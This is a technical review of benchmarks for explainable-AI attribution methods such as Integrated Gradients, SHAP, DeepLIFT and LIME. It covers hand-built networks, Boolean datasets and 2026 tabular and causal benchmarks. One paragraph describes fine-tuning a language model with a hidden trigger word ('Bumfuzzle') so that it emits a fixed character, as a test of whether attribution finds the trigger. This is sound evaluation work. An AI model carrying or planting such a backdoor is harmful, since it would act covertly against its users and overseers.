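In several of the earlier tests, a score graded as wrong may have accurately described a network that had not fully learned the rule behind the data. It is hard to tell whether the error lies in the score or the network, a difficulty researchers call the blame problem.

Setting the weights by hand removes the problem at its source, because the network then computes the rule exactly. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, published a library of such networks. Each one has a single kind of behaviour, much as a unit test in software engineering checks a single function:

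- **Weighted sum:** the output adds up the features, each multiplied by a fixed weight.
- **Conflicting features:** each numerical feature has an on/off partner that cancels its effect. For example, a normal temperature is less reassuring if the patient has just taken a drug against fever.
- **Pertinent negatives:** the value zero itself changes the output, as a heart rate of zero should.
- **Interaction:** an on/off feature determines the weight of a numerical one.
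- **Shared inputs:** some features add the same amount to every class's raw score, so they have no effect on the class probabilities.
- **Steep gradients:** a tiny change in the input can change the gradient a lot.
- **Boolean AND and OR:** the inputs are −1 for false and +1 for true.

The simplest of these networks computes a weighted sum. In an example from XAI-Units' *Quickstart*, the first of ten features has a value of −1.13 and an expected score of 1.07, so its weight must be about −0.95. The expected scores of all ten features add up to the network's output, −0.81.

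### Two networks worked by hand

The conflict and interaction tests can share one building block. Let x be a number between −10 and 10, and let c be 0 or 1:

g = ReLU(x − 10c) − ReLU(−x − 10c)

When c is 0, g equals x, because the first ReLU passes positive values and the second passes negative ones. When c is 1, both ReLUs receive negative numbers, so g equals 0.

These examples use weights that make the arithmetic easy. The network f = 3g is a conflict network, in which switching c on cancels the effect of x. The network f = 3x − 2g is an interaction network, in which x has a weight of 1 when c is 0 and 3 when c is 1. At x = 2 and c = 1, the ReLUs receive −8 and −12, so both output 0 and g is 0. The conflict network then outputs 0 and the interaction network outputs 6.

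Lee and colleagues define the expected scores by switching features from a baseline of zero to their actual values, one at a time. In the conflict test, they switch x first, which raises the output from 0 to 6. Switching c then lowers it back to 0, so the expected scores are 6 for x and −6 for c. In the interaction test, they switch c first, which has no effect while x is zero. Switching x then raises the output by 6, so the expected scores are 6 for x and 0 for c.

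| Scores for x and c | Conflict network | Interaction network |
|---|---|---|
| Expected scores | 6, −6 | 6, 0 |
| Expected scores with the opposite order | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |
| Input × gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Exact Shapley values | 3, −3 | 4, 2 |

On the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the ReLUs receive −8α and −12α, which are never positive. The gradient of g is therefore zero along the whole line, so g contributes nothing to the Integrated Gradients attributions in either network. These attributions are wrong on the conflict test and exactly right on the interaction test.

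If Lee and colleagues had reversed the order in both tests, the gradient-based methods would have been perfect on the conflict network and worse than Shapley values on the interaction network. Exact Shapley values average the two orders, so their error is the same under either order and cannot be zero on these networks.

Switching x first in the conflict test makes sense because scores of 0 and 0 don't show that turning c off would raise the output by 6. But the researcher still has to choose how to divide each output among the features, because setting the weights by hand determines only the outputs themselves.

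*CAFE* (2023) gives a related example with a small network for XNOR, the opposite of XOR. The input (1, 1) pushes both hidden units to zero, so many methods miss the conflict between the two features. *Hidden conflicts in neural networks and their implications for explainability*, by Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, argues that such conflicts also arise naturally in training, as a network combines inputs with opposing effects.

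### Errors on hand-built and trained networks

Lee and colleagues ran each test in five trials with 1,000 test examples and ten features, plus ten cancelling features in the conflict test. They also trained ordinary networks with three hidden layers of 100 units on the same data. Each cell below gives the average error on the hand-built network, then on the trained one.

| Test | Input × gradient | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP | LIME |
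|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 / 0.006 | 0 / 0.003 | 0 / 0.003 | 0 / 0.001 | 0 / 0.002 | 0 / 0.001 |
| Conflict | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.175 / 0.061 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.179 / 0.253 |
| Pertinent negatives | 11.9 / 0.95 | 0 / 0.35 | 0 / 0.35 | 0 / 0.22 | 0 / 0.30 | 0 / 0.25 |
| Interaction | 0 / 0.124 | 0 / 0.084 | 0 / 0.089 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.099 / 0.104 |
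| Shared inputs | 0 / 0.005 | 0 / 0.006 | 62.9 / 0.002 | 0 / 0.001 | 0 / 0.007 | 0 / 0.004 |
| Steep gradients | 1.90 / 96.6 | 1.90 / 17.9 | 1.90 / 17.5 | 0.83 / 1.00 | 2.09 / 4.65 | 1.97 / 55.2 |
| AND | 0.094 / 0.066 | 0 / 0.044 | 0 / 0.045 | 0.010 / 0.045 | 0.355 / 0.187 | 0.064 / 0.072 |
| OR | 3.287 / 0.066 | 0 / 0.034 | 0 / 0.033 | 0.010 / 0.034 | 0.352 / 0.180 | 0.064 / 0.063 |

Most rows give the mean squared difference from the expected scores. The shared-inputs row gives the mean squared score of the features that should score zero. The steep-gradients test has no expected scores, so its row shows how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. For ReLU(x − 100), moving x from 99.9 to 100.1 raises both the output and the Integrated Gradients score (with a zero baseline) from 0 to 0.1, but input × gradient jumps from 0 to 100.1. This row measures stability, not correctness,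 since a method that gave every input the same score would be perfectly stable.

KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate Shapley values, so the gap between them must come from how they estimate them. KernelSHAP probably used too few samples for 20 inputs. In a *Quickstart* run with six inputs, its error on the conflict test was 0.045, much closer to the 0.031 for Shapley sampling.

Errors were usually larger on the trained networks, as expected, because these networks don't compute the rule exactly. In the conflict test, however, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 on the hand-built networks to 0.060 on the trained ones, even though the trained networks predicted less accurately. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads a conflict over many hidden units, so that fewer gradients vanish.

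A more specific explanation is how the networks behave between valid inputs. The data contain only c = 0 and c = 1, but Integrated Gradients also evaluates the network at values in between. The function 3x(1 − c) gives the same outputs as 3g on every valid input, and it reduces the effect of x gradually as c rises. Its Integrated Gradients scores at (2, 1) are 3 and −3, the same as the Shapley values. If trained networks behave more like this function, the error of Integrated Gradients should move towards that of Shapley values in both tests. It did, falling to 0.060 on the conflict test and rising from 0 to 0.084 on the interaction test.

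Two networks can give the same output on every input that could occur and still get different gradient scores. Part of the error on the hand-built conflict network comes from its particular weights, which switch off a positive x as soon as c reaches a tenth of x.

The errors on AND and OR also depend on the hand-set weights. With inputs of −1 and +1, flipping the sign of every input and of the output turns AND into OR, so a fair comparison should give a method the same error on both. Input × gradient had the same error on the trained AND and OR networks, but its error on the hand-built OR network was 35 times as large as on the hand-built AND network. The difference must come from the slopes that the hand-set weights produce.

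### Baselines in the expected scores

The pertinent-negatives test depends on its baseline. Lee and colleagues write that a good method should give a nonzero score to a feature whose zero value affects the output. However, their printed definition of the expected score replaces the feature with zero and measures the change, so a feature that is already zero always has an expected score of zero.

If f = 5 × ReLU(1 − h), the output is 5 at h = 0 and 0 at h = 1. The expected score at h = 0 is then 5 − 5 = 0 with a baseline of 0, and 5 − 0 = 5 with a baseline of 1, which matches the stated aim.

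At h = 1, the expected score with a zero baseline is −5, and Integrated Gradients also gives −5. Input × gradient gives zero because the ReLU's input is exactly zero there, and standard software sets the ReLU's slope at zero to zero. A similar effect may explain why input × gradient was the only method in the table with an error on the hand-built version.

For AND and OR, zero isn't a valid input, so Lee and colleagues use a baseline with all inputs true when the output is false, and all inputs false when the output is true. They divide the change in output equally among the inputs that differ from the baseline. For an AND of ten inputs with two false, the output is 2 lower than at the baseline, so each false input accounts for a decrease of 1.

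The printed formula gives these inputs a score of +1, because it divides a negative change by a negative count. Integrated Gradients with the same baseline would give −1 on a simple AND network, and the method's reported error was zero, so the positive sign is probably a mistake only in the paper. The library provides no expected scores for general Boolean formulas, because they have no obvious baseline.

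### A fault in a library and a mismatched example

DeepLIFT's error of 62.9 on shared inputs led Lee and colleagues to find a discrepancy in Captum, the software library they used for the methods. The 2017 DeepLIFT paper recommends calculating each feature's contribution to each class's raw score, then normalising by subtracting the feature's average contribution over all classes. For example, if a feature adds 4 to each of three raw scores, its average contribution is 4, and subtracting that leaves zero for each class.

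Captum normalised the contributions when the analyst scored the class probabilities, but not when the analyst scored the raw scores. On the hand-built networks this gave:

| What DeepLIFT scored | Error |
|---|---|
| Class probabilities, with Captum's default normalisation | 62.9 |
| Raw scores without normalisation | 0.99 |
| Raw scores with normalisation | 0 |

The shared features do raise each raw score, so the middle result is not really a fault. The default version had an error of only 0.002 on the trained networks, so a test using only trained networks would not have revealed the discrepancy.

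With a hand-built network, an error can be blamed on the attribution method only if the network and the data match. One example in the *Quickstart* generates three networks for the pertinent-negatives test, then applies them to datasets generated separately from other random seeds. DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling each have an error of 52.8 in this example but zero in the paper, probably because the methods described one set of weights and the expected scores came from another.

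### Known behaviour without hand-set weights

Nobody can set the weights of an image classifier or a language model by hand, so Lee and colleagues instead trained such networks in ways that should make their behaviour predictable. On images of shapes against textured backgrounds, with every combination equally common, three gradient-based methods assigned about 95% of their importance to the shape in a convolutional network. The share was only about 70% in a vision transformer, which compares patches from all over the image. The lower figure could be an error in the methods, or the transformer may really use the background more.

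For text, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters to answer with one fixed Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They then measured how much importance each method assigned to this trigger word. Deleting one piece of text at a time scored 1.00, Shapley sampling 0.67 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. With a gentler version of the fine-tuning that preserved the model's other abilities, every method scored below 0.08. The researchers attribute the weakness of Integrated Gradients to its use of a straight line from a baseline to the input, because there is no text halfway between two words.

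### Boolean functions with every input checked

Using a small set of possible inputs is another way to separate the network's errors from the explanation method's. *Evaluation of Post-hoc XAI Approaches Through Synthetic Tabular Data* (Tritscher, Ring and colleagues, 2020) does this with Boolean functions. According to the University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets*, each dataset has 12 inputs and contains all 4,096 combinations exactly once. In the XOR dataset, only the first two inputs determine the label. An extra column lists which inputs are relevant in each example.

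The 4,096 combinations are the only possible inputs, so testing them all shows whether a network always agrees with the rule. Even if it does, its slopes between those inputs are still undetermined, as in the conflict test.

In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tritscher and colleagues at the University of Würzburg count an input as relevant if changing it would change the result. In "true AND false", for example, only the false input is relevant. They report that many of the eight methods they tested failed even on XOR, and that results got steadily worse as the functions became more complex.

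Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, repeated the experiment with networks trained to 100% accuracy. They measured how often the top-ranked inputs were exactly the relevant ones:

| Method | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 13.6% | 64.2% | 19.8% |
| Saliency | 84.2% | 74.2% | 68.4% |
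| DeepLIFT | 95.8% | 80.6% | 82.6% |
| Shapley values | 88.0% | 87.8% | 69.2% |
| KernelSHAP | 6.8% | 5.4% | 2.4% |
| B-ReX, their own method | 99.2% | 98.6% | 100% |

Picking two of the 12 inputs at random would be right 1.5% of the time on XOR, so KernelSHAP was close to guessing. The result for input × gradient is consistent with inputs coded as 0 and 1. An input of 0 then scores zero, so both XOR inputs can rank at the top only when both are 1, which is a quarter of the examples. Saliency, which doesn't multiply by the input, did much better on the same networks, so a poor network can't explain the gap between the two methods.

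Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues also dispute the original definition of relevance. In "true OR true", changing one input leaves the result true, so neither is decisive alone, yet they argue that both matter. They propose the degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other inputs that must change before this one becomes decisive. In "true OR true", k is 1, so each input has a responsibility of ½. In XOR, changing either input always changes the output, so k is 0 and both inputs have a responsibility of 1.

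They then compared the methods on random formulas, using a divergence that is zero when the scores and the responsibilities have the same proportions. For formulas with ten variables that could include NOT and XOR, B-ReX had a divergence of 0.072, Integrated Gradients 0.105, DeepLIFT 0.109, saliency 0.122 and Shapley values 0.269. B-ReX has an advantage here because it is designed to estimate responsibility. Shapley values divide a change in output from a baseline among the inputs, so even exact Shapley values would often differ from the responsibilities.

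### An XOR network with false certainty at the baseline

In the master's thesis *Evaluation of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Heurich (2021) tested XOR with a trained network small enough to inspect over its whole input space. He drew 10,000 points around the four corners of the unit square, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The network had one hidden layer of ten units and was about 99% accurate.

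He assumed that both inputs should get equal scores when they are equally far from the boundary at 0.5. If one input lies on the boundary, it should get a high score and the other a low one. He checked the first assumption by correlating the two inputs' scores over the regions near the corners, where the network was confident:

| Method | Correlation between the two inputs' scores |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.95 |
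| Information Bottleneck, which adds noise to find what the network needs | 0.52 |
| Input × gradient | 0.29 |
| Saliency | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.58 |

The output was flat over most of these regions, so saliency and input × gradient were zero there and their correlations mean little. Heurich concluded that Integrated Gradients was the worst method, with especially unequal scores at inputs such as (0, 1).

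The network is a likely cause of the result for Integrated Gradients. Heurich used a baseline of 0.5 for both inputs, and from that baseline the exact XOR formula gives the inputs equal scores. But very few training points lay near the centre of the square, and the network's output there was 1 instead of ½. Its output at (0, 1) is also about 1. Completeness requires the two scores to add up to the difference between these outputs, which is about zero, so the scores can be equal only if both are close to zero. Heurich noted the network's overconfidence at the centre but did not connect it to the result for Integrated Gradients. A network with hand-set weights and an output of ½ at the centre would have avoided the problem.

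### Running a network backwards

Heurich's other test used an invertible network, in which every layer can run in reverse. Other researchers had trained it on about 200,000 photographs of faces and added a linear classifier for 40 labels, such as "smiling" and "moustache". If f turns an image x into an internal code and w contains the classifier's weights for one label, an altered image is:

x̂ = f⁻¹(f(x) + αw)

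Changing α raises or lowers the label's score, and the inverse turns the new code back into a picture. The difference between a low-scoring and a high-scoring version shows approximately which pixels the network associates with the label. For "moustache", these pixels were mostly between the nose and the mouth. For "attractive", the background also became brighter, so a hand-drawn reference around the face would have wrongly treated importance in the background as an error. This answer comes from the trained network, but it covers only one of many directions of change.

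Integrated Gradients produced noisy maps for "smiling" with a black baseline. Using a less smiling version of the same face as the baseline gave a much clearer map that resembled the reference. The method multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, and Heurich found that nearly all of the improvement came from this difference. Since the difference is almost the same as the reference, the close match is weak evidence that the gradients identified the right pixels.

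## Grading the size of each score on tabular data in 2026

The climate benchmark and the hand-built networks came with a known score for every input, not just a list of the relevant ones. Two papers from 2026 also provide known scores for models trained on tabular data (data in rows and columns). *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) derives them from the formulas that generate the labels. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) derives them from simulated interventions on the inputs.

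### Three problems with three classes

Each of Katakam's datasets has 5,000 examples, 20 standardised inputs and three classes. A formula gives each class a score, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 shifts each score, and the label is the class with the highest result. The class scores are:

- **Linear:** three weighted sums of the first five inputs. The weights have random signs and sizes between 0.5 and 2.
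- **Sparse nonlinear:** sin(x₀) + x₁², x₂x₃ + x₄, and cos(x₀ + x₁) + x₃².
- **Interaction:** x₀x₁ + x₂, x₃x₄ + x₅, and x₀x₃ + x₁x₄.

The other 14 or 15 inputs are irrelevant. On the linear task, an input's true importance is its weight in the winning class's score multiplied by its distance from the mean. On the nonlinear tasks, true importance is the slope of the winning class's score with respect to the input, multiplied by the input's value. Katakam takes the absolute values of the true and estimated importances and rescales each set to sum to 1.

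Katakam ran the procedure with four random seeds, each with new data and a new network. The grading covered only the test examples that the network classified correctly, because a network that gives a wrong answer may have used the inputs differently from the formula.

### Filtering a gradient through the training data

Katakam's method starts from input × gradient and tries to remove the part of the gradient that comes from noise. It works in five steps:

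1. For every training example, compute the gradient g of the predicted class's score.
2. Multiply every pair of entries in g to form a square matrix, called the outer product, and average these matrices over the training examples. The result is M = average of ggᵀ.
3. Split M into perpendicular directions. Each direction has an eigenvalue, which is the average squared slope of the score along it. Keep the directions whose eigenvalue is more than 1% of the largest.
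4. Multiply the gradient of the example to be explained by the trimmed matrix. This scales the part of the gradient along each direction by that direction's eigenvalue.
5. Multiply each entry by the input's distance from its training mean.

For the linear function 3a − 2b, the filter does not change the shares. The gradient is (3, −2) everywhere, so M has rows (9, −6) and (−6, 4), and the filtered gradient is (39, −26). This is 13 times the original gradient, and rescaling removes that factor.

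The filter matters when gradients vary between examples. Suppose b is irrelevant, but stray weights make the gradient (3, 0.5) on half of the training examples and (3, −0.5) on the rest. M then has 9 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the filtered gradient is (27, 0.125) or (27, −0.125). If both inputs are one unit from their means, the filter cuts b's share of the importance from 14% to 0.5%. It would shrink the share of a relevant input with a slope of ±0.5 in the same way.

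### The results

The table gives the average rank correlation with the ground truth, followed by the share of importance assigned to irrelevant inputs. The last two rows are calculated for comparison.

| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katakam's filter | 0.707 / 0.066 | 0.516 / 0.244 | 0.534 / 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642 / 0.160 | 0.511 / 0.409 | 0.466 / 0.496 |
| LIME | 0.696 / 0.172 | 0.358 / 0.619 | 0.230 / 0.629 |
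| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 / 0.245 | 0.403 / 0.453 | 0.432 / 0.526 |
| Input × gradient | 0.521 / 0.299 | 0.400 / 0.461 | 0.431 / 0.536 |
| Equal importance for every input | – / 0.75 | – / 0.75 | – / 0.70 |
| Highest correlation without tied scores | 0.76 | 0.52 to 0.62 | 0.62 to 0.70 |

The filter had the best value in every column. It took at most 0.1 seconds on a test set that took SHAP about 33 seconds.

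The rank correlations are better than they look, because the irrelevant inputs are tied in the ground truth. On the linear task, a method that ranked the five relevant inputs perfectly would reach only 0.76, so the filter's 0.707 is close to the maximum.

The share of importance given to irrelevant inputs is harder to compare between methods, because it depends on how strongly a method exaggerates differences between scores. In the earlier five-feature example, irrelevant features received 24% of the importance. Cubing the scores would reduce this to 3% without changing their order. Katakam's filter does something similar, since it multiplies a gradient by a matrix of squared gradients. On the interaction task, the filter kept 19 of the 20 directions in the run that Katakam describes in detail, so most of the improvement there must come from this rescaling rather than from discarding directions.

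Two related methods use a square root to avoid this effect. In *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026), Hui, Abbot and Webber multiply the square root of M by the input's distance from the mean. They choose the root because it converts squared slopes back to the scale of slopes. In *AGOP as Explanation* (2026), Katakam's own method for images scales each pixel's gradient by the square root of its entry on the diagonal of M.

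Some of the importance assigned to irrelevant inputs may also be accurate. The networks classified every training example correctly, including those whose labels the noise had changed. Katakam attributes the errors on new data to label noise alone. But by a rough calculation, a classifier that used the exact formulas would be right about 89% of the time on the interaction task, compared with 84.0% for the network. The network had therefore overfitted, probably by using irrelevant inputs. A filter that hides this use gets a better grade but describes the network less accurately.

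### A near-tie on real data

Katakam also ran a remove-and-retrain test on two real datasets, one on income and one on credit-card defaults, replacing the highest-ranked inputs with their averages. Averaged over removals of up to half of the inputs, accuracy across the five methods ranged from 78.8% to 80.1% on the income data and from 74.9% to 76.7% on the credit data. Lower accuracy is better in this test, and the new method came last on the income data and third on the credit data.

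Katakam concludes that the methods find comparably important inputs. The test uses one ranking for the whole dataset, so it provides little evidence about scores for single examples. The credit result is also weak evidence because Katakam's network did no better than always predicting the larger class. The network was 77.4% accurate before any inputs were removed, and 77.88% of the customers belong to that class, according to OpenML, a public repository of datasets.

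### A ground truth that shares a method's formula

On the nonlinear tasks, the ground truth is input × gradient, computed on the true class score instead of on the network. A method that uses a different formula can therefore lose points even when the network is perfect.

For the score x₀x₁ + x₂ at x₀ = 1, x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 1, the ground truth gives 1.5 to x₀, 1.5 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, so x₂ ranks last. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline splits the product equally and gives 0.75, 0.75 and 1, so x₂ ranks first. Its attributions add up to the output of 2.5, while the ground-truth values add up to 4. Both sets of values are correct by their own definitions, but the benchmark accepts only the ground truth as correct.

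This choice makes the comparison with Integrated Gradients and SHAP less informative, but it does not explain the filter's lead over plain input × gradient, which has the same advantage.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) shows how large such an effect can be. Its tabular problem has three inputs, each with 101 possible values from 0 to 1. The true importance of an input is the change in the trained network's output when the input falls by one step of 0.01. Because this ground truth is computed from the network itself, poor training cannot cause the errors. But a change over such a small step is almost the same as a slope. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the absolute gradient scored 0.980 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.642. The climate benchmark, which used contributions as its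 ground truth, ranked the two methods in the opposite order.

Katakam's benchmark also cannot detect sign errors, because it uses only absolute values. The filter can cause such errors. Suppose nearly all training examples have the gradient (2, −2), and the example being explained has (1, 0.5). The filter in effect replaces this example's gradient with the usual one, (2, −2), which gives the second input the wrong sign and the same size as the first.

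### Why the score of a single class is the wrong standard

The label depends only on which class has the highest score, and therefore only on the differences between scores. Katakam's ground truth uses the winning class's score alone. Suppose a linear problem with two inputs has these weights:

| Class | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ | Score at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | −1 | 1 |
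| Third | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Raising x₁ by one unit adds 2 to all three scores, so x₁ never affects the label. At (1, 1) the first class has the highest score, and its terms are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Katakam's ground truth therefore gives x₁ two thirds of the importance, although the correct share is zero.

Katakam draws the weights at random, so an exact case like this is very unlikely, but partial cases are common. An input's three weights all have the same sign a quarter of the time. On average, a third of the squared weight is common to all three classes and doesn't affect the labels.

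The opposite error occurs on the interaction task, where x₅ appears only in the second class's score. When the label is the first class, the ground truth gives x₅ an importance of zero, the same as an irrelevant input. But raising x₅ far enough would change the label to the second class, and a method that gave x₅ credit for this would get a lower grade.

The flaw also affects how the networks are graded, because they learn from labels. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that adding the same function to every class score leaves the predictions and the training loss unchanged, but can change the gradient of each score arbitrarily. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) explains that training therefore does not push a network toward any particular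 choice of that function. In the example above, a network with weights of (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0) would predict every label correctly. An accurate score for that network would assign x₁ zero importance, but the benchmark would count this as an error.

Katakam's linear network seems to have learned mostly the differences between the class scores. The filter kept only two directions on that task, which matches the two independent differences among three classes. The three original sets of weights would usually need three directions.

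Scores for single classes can also mislead on large networks. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a modified version of VGG19, an image classifier, with the same class probabilities as the original. Heatmaps based on the modified class scores tend to look the same whatever class the network assigns to the image, but the modification does not change heatmaps based on the probabilities.

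One remedy is to differentiate the probability of the class, which depends on all the scores. In the example, this gives gradients of 0 for x₁ and 0.28 for x₂. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) likewise found that working back from the probability, rather than the class's score, explains why the network chose that class over the others. However, probabilities saturate, and Katakam's networks gave their chosen class an average probability of at least 98%. The difference between the two highest scores avoids both problems. At (1, 1), its gradients are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

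This flaw affects the rank correlations, because they compare the methods' scores with the flawed importances of the relevant inputs. It doesn't affect the list of irrelevant inputs, because those inputs appear in none of the class scores. The shared-inputs test of XAI-Units correctly gives an input like x₁ an expected score of zero.

### Causal effects as the known answer

In an October 2026 paper, Michiels and colleagues measure an input's importance by what would happen if someone changed it in the world. In their benchmark, some inputs cause others, so changing one can affect the model's output both directly and through the inputs it influences.

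Suppose a model computes F = x₁ + x₂, and x₂ always equals x₁ because x₁ causes it. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of 1. But setting x₁ to 0 would make x₂ 0 as well, so the output would fall by 2.

Causal Integrated Gradients adds this indirect effect. The analyst supplies a causal graph of the inputs, and a second model learns to predict each input from its causes. Each input's score then has two parts:

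- The direct part is computed as in Integrated Gradients, but uses only the change in the input that its causes do not explain.
- The indirect part multiplies the input's change by its effect on other inputs and by their effect on the output, then adds the results along the path.

In the example, x₁ gets 1 directly and 1 through x₂, for a total of 2. x₂ gets 0 because x₁ explains all of the change in x₂. The scores still add up to the change in output.

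The ground truth is the conditional average treatment effect, which is the model's expected output with an input set to its actual value, minus its expected output with that input set to the baseline. The other root inputs, those with no causes in the graph, stay at their observed values. For x₁ the effect is 2, which matches the new method's score. For x₂ it is 1, because setting x₂ to 0 while x₁ stays at 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. Integrated Gradients also gives x₂ a score of 1, but the new method gives it 0. Michiels and colleagues describe the 0 as correct because x₂ adds nothing beyond what x₁ already explains, but their own ground truth for x₂ is 1.

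The two true effects add up to 3, but the output changes by only 2, so no complete method could reproduce both effects exactly. The researchers therefore compare rankings instead of sizes. They use raw scores, so signs count, unlike in Katakam's benchmark.

The benchmark uses five random graphs at each size, from 100 to 1,000 inputs. Inputs depend on their causes through formulas that are linear, level off or include interactions, plus noise. The target is a weighted sum of a random fifth of the inputs. The model is a LASSO regression, so the benchmark tests a gradient method, but not on a neural network. The grade is the rank correlation between the scores and the true effects, calculated for 100 examples per run.

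On root inputs, the new method's correlation was nearly perfect. The correlation was slightly lower for Shapley values that use the same causal information, and far lower for Integrated Gradients. The researchers present these results only as graphs. The new method also did best when they graded all inputs, but the emphasis on root inputs favours it because indirect effects matter most there. For an input that causes no others, Integrated Gradients gives the exact effect on a linear model.

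The Shapley method was also at a disadvantage because, to limit its running time, the researchers gave it fewer samples on problems with 464 or more inputs.

### How much depends on the graph

The new method receives the causal graph that defines the right answers, and in the main comparison it also receives the exact formulas linking the inputs, while Integrated Gradients receives neither. When the researchers supplied only the graph and learned the formulas from data, the results were almost the same, so the graph is the essential information.

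They tested its importance on simulated gene data from a program called Dyngen. The data describe up to 10,000 cells and more than 2,300 genes, and a neural network predicts how far each cell has developed. The known answer is a list of the genes that drive development in the simulation. On a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one 100, the method scored 97.8 with the correct graph. The researchers then changed some of the links among the driving genes:

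| Change to the graph | 25% of links | 50% of links | 75% of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding false links | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| Removing true links | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Reversing true links | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

False links did little harm, probably because the second model learned that they had almost no effect. Reversed links did the most harm, which matters in practice because a correlation between two genes often does not show which one influences the other. An unrecorded common cause also leads to errors, because the method attributes its influence to the inputs it affects.

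Causal Integrated Gradients does more than copy the graph. The simulated cells pass through six transitions, each driven by its own genes, while the graph is the same for every cell. It ranked the correct genes significantly higher for all six transitions. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, did so for two, and Integrated Gradients for none.

Giving credit to indirect causes breaks the dummy axiom, because an input that the model never reads can get a nonzero score. Michiels and colleagues accept this and say the method is meant to describe the data, not to debug a model. Their standard also differs from association with the target, because a suppressor with no influence on other inputs would still get credit for its direct effect on the output.

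For real cells treated with interferon-β, an immune signal, the researchers had only an approximate graph from published research. Of the ten genes that Integrated Gradients ranked highest, 94% to 100% clearly changed activity after treatment, depending on the cell type, compared with 34% to 52% for the causal method. The researchers attribute the gap to the causal method's tendency to favor genes that regulate others, which often change little themselves. The causal method did rank regulators that respond to interferon higher than the other methods did, but the researchers had to identify those regulators with another statistical method, so the test has no exact answer.
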